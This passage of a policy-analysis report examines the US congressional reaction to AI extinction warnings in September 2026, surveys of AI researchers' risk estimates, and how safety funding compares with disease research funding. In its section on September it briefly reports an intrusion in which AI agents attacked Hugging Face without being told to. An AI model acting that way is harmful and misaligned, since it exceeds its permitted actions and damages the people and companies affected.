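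Members of Congress made several proposals the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted an agency like those that regulate nuclear energy and aircraft, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Others were more cautious about restricting AI, including Moran, who had co-written the kill switch bill but still told colleagues that "we need AI to flourish".

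Some of the most important work was already under way. The Indian Express reports that John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and had said in July that it would address "catastrophic risks". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 14 September Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, a provision that many supporters of regulation opposed.

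On 10 September a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any," and added that he was concerned about what would happen if the United States didn't win the race. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly expressed support.

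Solender reported that the House would meet on only four more days before the election on 3 November. By 16 September the chance to legislate before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The pressure didn't stop at once. On 24 September *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senator Todd Young of Indiana had warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids.

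On 29 September, Trump and executives from six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the accord's terms. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax", so signing any document about superintelligence was a concession. It also let him say that he had acted, which Kingdon describes as one way a policy window closes.

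### What was new in September

The Hugging Face intrusion gave members of Congress a case of AI agents attacking a real company without being told to, which the signers of the 2023 extinction statement had lacked. Representative Josh Gottheimer called it "a real warning sign". The intrusion was sudden and rare and suggested that worse might follow, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires.

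Its timing is harder to reconcile with his account. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, but Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about the breach on 9 September, seven weeks later and one day after Coxon's post. The summer recess may explain some of the delay, and the senators had more to ask about after METR published its findings in late August. But the House was still in recess when Coxon posted, and its members responded within a day. The intrusion probably mattered mainly by making Coxon's warning easier to believe.

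Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said this was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". That can't be true of everyone involved, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified alongside Amodei in July 2023 before a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal and Hawley led. But Coxon had no product to sell, and he gave up his equity in Anthropic. Few people would do that if they thought the danger was imaginary, so his warning is better evidence of sincere belief than an executive's. He may have lost less than it sounds, though, because most of his equity had probably not vested after four months.

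An insider's resignation alone wasn't enough to cause this reaction. Mrinank Sharma, who had built a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", but there was no similar rush in Congress. He had written about several interconnected crises, which gave legislators no specific problem to solve. He also left before the intrusion and much further ahead of the election. The two resignations differ in too many ways to tell why Coxon's was more effective.

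The replies from colleagues may have been the most important difference. Coxon had made a claim about what AI developers believed, and other developers could confirm it directly. Their replies established that some developers were sincerely afraid, but not that their fears were justified. The sequence resembles Granovetter's model, in which one person speaks out regardless of what others do, and more people join in as the number who have spoken grows. On 10 September NBC published interviews with Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic, and Amodei's essay appeared two days later.

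The resemblance could be misleading, however. Christiano had been publishing on AI safety for ten years, and Amodei had signed the extinction statement. People like them had already spoken publicly. Journalists may simply have become more interested in views that these people already held and would have shared with anyone who asked.

The change in what was safe to say is easier to see among politicians. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, went on the talk show *The View* and called the danger "scary stuff". A senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would tell Solender so only anonymously, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. In the years before the 2023 statement, worried researchers had confided in David Krueger. If a cascade had since made doubt embarrassing, we would expect sceptics to be the ones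 seeking privacy, but one anonymous politician is weak evidence for that.

Opponents of regulation described the episode as something close to an availability cascade that campaigners had organised. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, said on Fox News that the warnings were "designed to scare the public". Others pointed to links between Anthropic staff and organisations that campaign on extinction risk. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Most members of Congress did respond too quickly to have examined any technical evidence, which fits Kuran and Sunstein's account well. But Hubinger and Christiano were drawing on their own knowledge rather than merely repeating what they had heard. Campaigners can also organise around a real danger, so proof of coordination would not show that the fear was exaggerated.

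The election explains the content of the response better than its start. With eight weeks to go, Democrats had a good reason to promise action in 2027 and blame Republicans for inaction, and several did. Kingdon's account also explains why so many proposals appeared at once and none passed. Legislators and their staff had already drafted several, but the president opposed regulation and almost no voting days were left. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, used Kingdon's image when he wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now". But Kingdon's account would have fitted other outcomes almost as easily, since if a law had passed, one could have said that the window was wide enough.

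The intrusion, the resignation, the replies and the approaching election all came within four months, so this case alone can't show how much each contributed. Comparing Congress with the British and Canadian parliaments might help, because legislators there could read the same post and the same reports on Hugging Face without facing a national election that autumn. If they reacted as strongly, the American election can't have mattered much. Separating the effects of Coxon's post and his colleagues' replies would be harder, because hardly anyone heard about the post without the replies.

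### Whether attention lasted after September

The economist Anthony Downs would have expected attention to fall again. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. At first, only specialists care about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Next, they gradually realise how much a solution would cost. Interest then declines as they become discouraged or bored. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began, because the organisations and programmes created at the peak tend to survive.

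Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem doesn't hurt most people directly, when solving it would threaten arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and when the problem stops being exciting. AGI risk meets the first two conditions, because nobody feels it in daily life and the companies that would have to slow down are very powerful.

An earlier burst of attention followed his pattern quite closely. In 2023 Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI and brought in technology leaders from across the country. The group published a report in 2024, but little legislation followed. By November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper was complaining about "a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

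The reaction in September 2026 showed some of the second stage's enthusiasm. Representative Greg Landsman told Solender that reducing the federal debt would take decades, but that regulating AI was "so straightforward". Warnings about the downsides also came early. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the Sanders and Casar ban a "profound mistake" that would give China an advantage.

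Polls show that many Americans were still worried in October, but they can't show a trend because the questions differed. In mid-September about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that concern fell, because a person can be concerned about a risk without thinking it high.

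The October poll is more useful for comparing dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Among Democrats, 40% saw the risk of extinction as high, compared with 24% of Republicans. Some fear of AI predated the summer. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in a Chapman University survey from the spring, AI harming the political process was Americans' third greatest fear and AI harming the economy was their seventh.

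Voters still ranked AI as a whole below older issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in late October. A separate survey, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and an NBC exit poll suggested that AI had helped them. Twenty-three percent of voters called the issue crucial to their choice and another 33% called it a major factor, but sources differ on what the issue was. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the question as covering AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. Voters also passed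 more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. People who object to their electricity bills may vote the same way as people who fear extinction, and much of this result probably came from voters concerned about their bills.

In Congress, interest continued after the election, but few of the September proposals had advanced by 1 December.

| Proposal or body | Position by 1 December 2026 |
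|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee, four months after its introduction |
| FRONTIER Act, on oversight of the most advanced AI | A Democratic sponsor was rewriting it, without her Republican partner's agreement |
| Special or joint committee on AI | Supporters in both houses, no decision |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Launched in November with more than two dozen members |
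| $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2027–29 | Proposed but not enacted |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Hubinger had named this kind of self-improvement as his main worry, so at least one idea from September survived in a fairly technical form. The proposed money for testing is also concrete but may not last. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Republicans hoped to pass the bill that contains it before the Democrats took over in January.

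The proposed special committee is a weaker sign of attention than it seems. Solender's anonymous sceptic supported the idea because other members' staff would then not have to learn about AI. Some incoming committee leaders opposed it to protect their own authority, and Cruz said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". He still hoped the two parties would agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

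Meanwhile, other AI stories competed for Congress's attention. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had a close relationship with a woman whom American intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. Huang resigned but returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. Members of both parties pushed for stricter controls on chip exports, and congressional committees summoned Huang for early December. In late November, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) recorded promises to investigate Nvidia, government surveillance and Google's treatment of schools. The Senate also voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on energy permits that included protection for people whose electricity bills might rise because of data centres.

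These events don't yet confirm Downs's prediction, and because he gave no timetable, nothing that happened within three months could refute it. Attention to AI in general had clearly not collapsed by December, when Schumer's office was promising to make AI a top priority of the new Senate majority. But legislators working on AI were spending more of their time on chips and data centres, where they had voters to please and a scandal to investigate. We would expect this from Downs's first condition, because people who live near a data centre are reminded of the problem every day, whereas it takes a new warning or incident to remind people of the risk of extinction.

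The new caucus and Lieu's election to the fourth-highest post among House Democrats may help keep Congress's attention on the subject between such events. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act and the superintelligence ban reintroduce them, or a committee holds a hearing on them, that will be better evidence of lasting attention than what members said in September.

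## AI researchers' stated concern compared with the work and money spent

In September 2026, while members of Congress were reacting to Jacob Coxon's warning, the research project AI Impacts published a survey on how likely AI researchers thought such a catastrophe was. Katja Grace, who leads the project, had collected the answers in December 2024, so neither the warning nor the attack on Hugging Face could have influenced them. Her team had asked similar questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so one can check whether researchers started doing more about AGI risk because they had come to think it was larger.

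### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022, 2,778 for 2023 and 1,580 for 2024. All had published at leading AI venues, which were two conferences in the first two surveys and five conferences and a journal in the later two.

Respondents estimated the arrival date of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe.

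| Round | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | Median chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 catastrophe figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and is the chance that high-level machine intelligence has "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction. The figures from 2022 onward are the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2024 results come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

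The last step in the table may not be a real rise. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few people change their minds. The mean moved much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a mean of 16.2% in 2023, and the 2024 mean was 18.3%. If about half the respondents saw this question in 2024, as in 2023, and the answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points. The increase of 2.1 points would then be slightly less than two standard errors, so chance could account for it.

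Wording alone can also produce a difference of this size. AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of the question, including one that asks only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer critics, that version already had a median of 10% in 2022 and 2023. Loss of control is only one way AI might cause a catastrophe, so if respondents were consistent, their answers to the narrower question wouldn't be higher than their answers to the general one. The response rate also fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, which may have changed the mix of respondents. The safest reading is that researchers' estimate of the danger rose little, if at all, after 2023.

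Their expected dates changed far more. In 2016 they expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years, and by the end of 2024 they expected it in 18. The largest shift, of 12 years, came between the 2022 survey and the next one. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, announced on 4 August that she had just finished collecting that year's answers, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

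The dates also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap between the answers to these two questions was even larger in 2023, at more than 69 years. But the date for occupations moved earlier too, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Neither date is very reliable on its own, but the shift in both shows that researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner, though they did not judge it much more likely to end in catastrophe.

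### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. The question on how good or bad its effects would be does require that assumption, but the question behind the 10% figure asks about future AI advances of any kind, so someone who thinks such machines are impossible can answer 0%.

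Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do or when it would exist. AI Impacts concedes part of this objection. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the estimate. Headlines that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity were therefore wrong about what researchers had said.

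A further worry is that frightened researchers may be keener to answer. Paul Christiano gave an example in an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He supposed that people concerned about the risk were three times as likely to respond, in which case a reported 40% who give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would really be about 20%. In general, if the reported share is $s$ and such people are $k$ times as likely as others to respond, the true share is

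$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}.$$

In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If $k = 3$, the true share would be 26%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, so correcting for the same bias would put the true median between 1% and 10%. Even after this large correction, a substantial minority of the field would still be seriously worried.

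Grace doubts that the bias is nearly this strong. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risks, and 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey because AI frightened them.

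Self-selection has a much clearer effect when people know the subject in advance. At a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's median answer beforehand to nearly the same question was between 40% and 60%. Self-selection doesn't explain the whole difference, because the questionnaire added the condition that AI development goes unimpeded, and AI had improved since 2023.

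Some biases probably work in the other direction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to answer in 2023, and those who answered gave higher estimates. The 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with 12 current and former employees of these companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviewers approached people they knew, and many worked on safety, so the interviews can't show what company researchers typically think.

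Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts leaves out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore survey emails, as she had. Other critics distrust the survey because AI Impacts has taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has campaigned on AGI risk. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to raise the response rate. The funding is a reason to check the methods carefully, and the survey handles non-response better than most surveys of AI researchers do.

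It is harder to know whether respondents meant the numbers they gave. If people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5% may be what people write when they feel unsure. In a separate study by Karger and colleagues, one group first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and was then asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers. She is right that it would be odd for thousands of technically trained people to write 5% when they meant 0.00001%. Still, the survey can't show very precisely how large researchers think the risk is, though it does refute the claim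 that hardly any of them take the possibility seriously.

### How AGI risk ranks beside other dangers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares AI with other causes of a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In May and June 2026, the institute questioned a panel of AI experts about two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

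In the rapid future, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. In the slow future, the median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe was 2%. The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Under the simple model of how to divide attention, AI would receive those shares of all efforts against global catastrophes if it were as tractable as the other dangers.

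*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 24 risks from AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They put the chance above 10% for 18 risks if nothing unusual was done, and for five if practical safeguards were in place: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power.

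The most important difference between these studies is what counts as a catastrophe.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Median or group estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | The same | By 2030 | 1% |
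| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi study, dangerous capabilities | Catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or losses above $100 billion | By 2030 | 21.5% |

The Delphi study's 21.5% figure, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, is more than 20 times the 1% that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for the same year, even with rapid progress. The two groups don't necessarily disagree, because an outage at a few large banks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Quoting only the Delphi figure would badly mislead readers about how likely experts think mass death is. The study is useful for ranking AI's dangers, but most of what it measured isn't AGI risk.

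AI researchers also rank AGI risk lower than their own probability estimates would suggest. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Seventy-seven percent thought the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but only 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main worry in an open-ended question. Only 4% of those invited took part, but non-response alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between this result and those of AI Impacts.

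A researcher who multiplied probability by harm would find that a 10% chance of extinction outweighed almost any amount of misinformation. Perhaps few researchers think this way. They may also have expected most of that risk to fall more than thirty years ahead, or had in mind an outcome less severe than extinction. A researcher who works on deepfakes and ignores extinction is still acting consistently with one of her answers, though not with the other. So critics who accuse the field of ignoring its own estimates have a weaker case than it seems from the 10% figure.

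The answers don't support a single policy either. In 2024, 34% of researchers said a faster pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. Researchers who worry about catastrophe are also often optimists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey round, found that 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

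### How much work and money went to safety

Far more AI researchers regard the danger from AI as real than have made it a particular interest. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable, but just 10.3% said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace uses the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Even that may be too high, since social impacts include unemployment as well as extinction.

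Researchers had also been asking for more safety work for years. In 2016, 47% wanted society or the field to give AI safety a higher priority. In a 2019 survey, published as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the share was 68%, and in AI Impacts' 2024 round, 72% wanted more safety research. Each survey asked respondents to compare with the level at the time, and safety research was growing throughout, so the demand for more was at least as common after the growth as before it.

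The answers are limited evidence that researchers thought the work still fell short of what was necessary, because respondents could say yes without naming the research that should shrink to make room. The 2019 survey also defined safety broadly, to include making AI "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what its operator intends, so a researcher who only wanted fewer software failures would have said yes.

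Despite the concern expressed in these answers, the people working on the gravest risks are a small minority of those working on AI, even by a generous count. 80,000 Hours counts a few thousand people working on AI's most important challenges, including people in policy and other areas as well as technical researchers. By comparison, AI Impacts found email addresses for about 20,000 people who had published at just six venues in a single year, and many more people work on AI without publishing there.

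Philanthropic money, such as Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety research, is easier to trace because foundations publish their grants. Public money has been harder to secure. Even if Congress approves the proposed $300 million over three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, only part of it would go to AGI risk, because the center also works on security and technical standards. These sums are much smaller than what companies spend on computers to train and run their models.

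Budgets may still understate how much attention governments are giving the subject, because restricting a model costs them little. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the panel answered, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't meet the institute's definition because the models had already been released.

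In the Delphi study, experts assigned the highest responsibility for dealing with AI's risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that responsibility had three parts: how far an organisation ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. AI companies score highly on all three, so it is especially important to measure their spending.

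Spending to reduce AGI risk is hard to measure because companies would do some of the same work for commercial reasons. Suppose a company spends $100 million on making its models do what people want, but would have spent $95 million of that anyway because customers won't pay for a model that doesn't follow instructions. The company could accurately report $100 million in alignment spending. For AGI risk, the more informative figure is the remaining $5 million, which nobody outside the company can see and its managers may never have worked out. Counts of alignment papers have the same problem because they include research that would have been done anyway.

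The amount of AI safety research and its share of all AI research can also lead to different conclusions. If safety papers and AI papers overall both triple, three times as much safety work is being done, but the field hasn't changed its priorities. The amount matters for judging whether enough people are working on the problem, but the share is better evidence of whether researchers have become more willing to work on it.

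### Whether attention followed concern

Set beside the events described earlier, the survey answers fit poorly with the idea that attention grew because researchers thought the danger had grown.

| Period | What AI researchers said | What happened to attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Median 5% for extremely bad outcomes; 47% wanted more priority for safety | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave researchers usable problems |
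| 2019 | 68% wanted more priority for safety | Alignment had little commercial use |
| 2020–22 | Median for catastrophe 5% in 2022; expected dates almost unchanged since 2016 | Interest in alignment surged after GPT-3 |
| 2023 | Median still 5%; expected date 12 years earlier | Leading researchers spoke publicly of extinction; governments met at Bletchley |
| 2024 | Median 10%, mean slightly higher; expected date another five years earlier | Governments dropped "safety" from the summit's title |

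In 2016, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction, yet hardly anyone David Krueger met at conferences wanted to discuss the risk. An estimate that high justified much more attention than researchers gave it, unless they thought there was nothing useful to do.

The surge in alignment research from 2020 is difficult to attribute to rising concern. By the summer of 2022, when the surge was well under way, neither the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe nor the expected date of high-level machine intelligence had moved much. But alignment had become necessary to make GPT-3 a good product. The desire for more safety research had grown earlier, between 2016 and 2019. This goodwill may have made it easier for people to enter the field once there were jobs, but it had not been enough to bring them in by itself.

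Public alarm in 2023 is consistent with another survey result: expected dates shortened sharply between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. It makes sense to speak up about a danger that seems 24 years away when it had recently seemed 37 years away. However, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have caused both changes independently, by giving researchers a reason to revise their dates and giving journalists and politicians a reason to contact researchers.

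Elite attention also diverged from researchers' concern. Between the 2023 and 2024 survey rounds, researchers' estimates held steady or rose slightly and their expected dates moved closer, while governments were putting innovation and inclusion beside safety in their summit documents. Ministers were evidently not adjusting their agendas to the average AI researcher's opinion, and they would have had trouble doing so because AI Impacts published the 2024 results about 21 months after collecting them.

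### What the timing can show about cause

The surveys are more useful for ruling out simple explanations than for establishing one. The median researcher's estimate of the danger stayed the same while alignment research grew substantially before 2022, so a rise in that estimate didn't cause the growth.

Rising concern among a minority of researchers could still have caused AI safety to grow. Suppose one researcher in twenty raised her estimate of the risk from 5% to 50% and switched to safety. The median would stay at 5%, but a field as small as AI safety could grow several times over. The professors who confided in Krueger from 2021 on may have been among this minority. Testing this would require knowing whether the people who moved into safety had changed their estimates before they moved, which averages for the whole field can't show.

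Attention can also produce concern. Researchers who read that Geoffrey Hinton fears extinction may raise their own estimates out of respect for him, as in the cascades Kuran and Sunstein described. The 2023 survey round offers some evidence against a strong effect. AI Impacts ran it in the autumn, months after Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement, and the median estimate was the same as in 2022. Expanding the survey from two venues to six could have hidden a small change, but probably not a large one.

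It is also not yet clear how the events of September 2026 affected researchers' opinions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first days of October, and that almost 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. This is slightly more than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024, but the margin of error with 103 respondents is about nine percentage points, and the two surveys asked different questions.

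Following the same people over time would be much more informative than comparing averages. Vael Gates came closest to doing this by recontacting the researchers months after their 2022 interviews. Far more of them said their beliefs had changed than said they had started new work. Gates had no control group and relied on what people remembered, but the gap suggests that researchers can become more concerned about AGI risk without changing what they work on.

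## How attention has followed importance for other risks

Nobody can check AI researchers' estimates of a catastrophe against a record, because no such catastrophe has happened. Diseases are easier to study because health agencies estimate each one's burden, which is the number of years of healthy life people lose to it through illness, disability and early death. Dividing the amount of research on a disease by its burden shows roughly how much attention it gets relative to the harm it does.

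### Research effort and disease burden

*Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) compared the worldwide burden of 111 conditions in 2002 and 2004 with the number of medical articles on each in the following year. It also estimated the market for treating each condition by multiplying the healthy years lost in each country by that country's income per head, then summing across countries. Each extra $10 billion of market was associated with 3.6% more articles. Among conditions with equal markets, ten million more healthy years lost were associated with 5.1% fewer articles, though chance could explain that result. The abstract reports a significant negative relationship for every type of article, but in the detailed results it is significant at the usual 5% level only for clinical trials.

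Evans and colleagues concluded that research follows the market and not the burden of disease. The contrast is too sharp, because their market measure is itself burden weighted by income. Let $d_{ic}$ be the healthy years that condition $i$ takes in country $c$, and $y_c$ that country's income per head. Then

$$\text{burden}_i = \sum_c d_{ic}, \qquad \text{market}_i = \sum_c y_c\, d_{ic}.$$

Each extra year lost to a disease, anywhere, increases both the market and the burden. In the estimates for all articles, the positive effect of the market outweighs the negative effect of the burden wherever income per head is above roughly $1,500 a year. That threshold is very uncertain, but it implies that more illness brought more research except among the world's poorest people. In a separate result that fits this reading, ten million more years lost to a disease within a single country were associated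 with 74% more articles by that country's researchers.

*Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues, 2020) examined articles on 134 diseases published from 2010 to 2014. Rich countries had about 10% of the disease burden and published nearly 80% of the articles. Diseases that weigh more heavily on rich countries, such as colon cancer, got about ten times as many articles per year of healthy life lost as diseases found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria. Only 3% of rich countries' articles were about the second group, but these made up more than half of the world's research on it.

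Several studies have asked how well burden predicts what the NIH spends on research into each disease.

| Study | Conditions | Year of funding | Variation in funding that burden explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillum and colleagues | 29 | 1996 | 39% |
| Gillum and colleagues | 29 | 2006 | 33% |
| Ballreich and colleagues | 46 | 2019 | 29% |
| Carter and Gevorkian | 26, without HIV/AIDS | Average over 13 years, 1996–2019 | 13% |

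The last figure is much lower mainly because of the scale. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) and *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) used logarithms, which keep a few very large programmes from dominating the result. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) used plain percentages of the total. On that scale a single outlier can hide the pattern, and the relationship almost vanished when HIV/AIDS was included. Ballreich and colleagues' data show the same effect, with a simple correlation between burden and funding of 0.34 in 2019 and a logarithmic result that corresponds to a correlation of 0.54.

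Comparing the logarithms of burden and funding is a better way to tell whether more harmful diseases generally get more money. Ballreich and colleagues estimate that a disease with ten times the burden gets about 3.5 times the funding. In the simple allocation model at the start, if two such diseases were equally tractable, splitting a budget between them 3.5 to 1 instead of 10 to 1 would be equivalent to losing only about 6% of it.

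Some diseases receive far more or far less research funding than their burden would predict. In 2019, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease often caused by smoking, took 12 times as many healthy years from Americans as HIV/AIDS did, but the NIH spent one twenty-seventh as much on it. Gillum and colleagues found that in 2006, funding for depression, injuries and COPD was furthest below the level their burden predicted, while funding for AIDS, diabetes and conditions around birth was furthest above it.

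NIH funding has also been very slow to respond to changes in disease burden. Between 2008 and 2019, changes in burden and changes in funding had a correlation of only 0.08. A disease's funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in 2019 funding, and adding burden and the cost of care raised this only to 89%.

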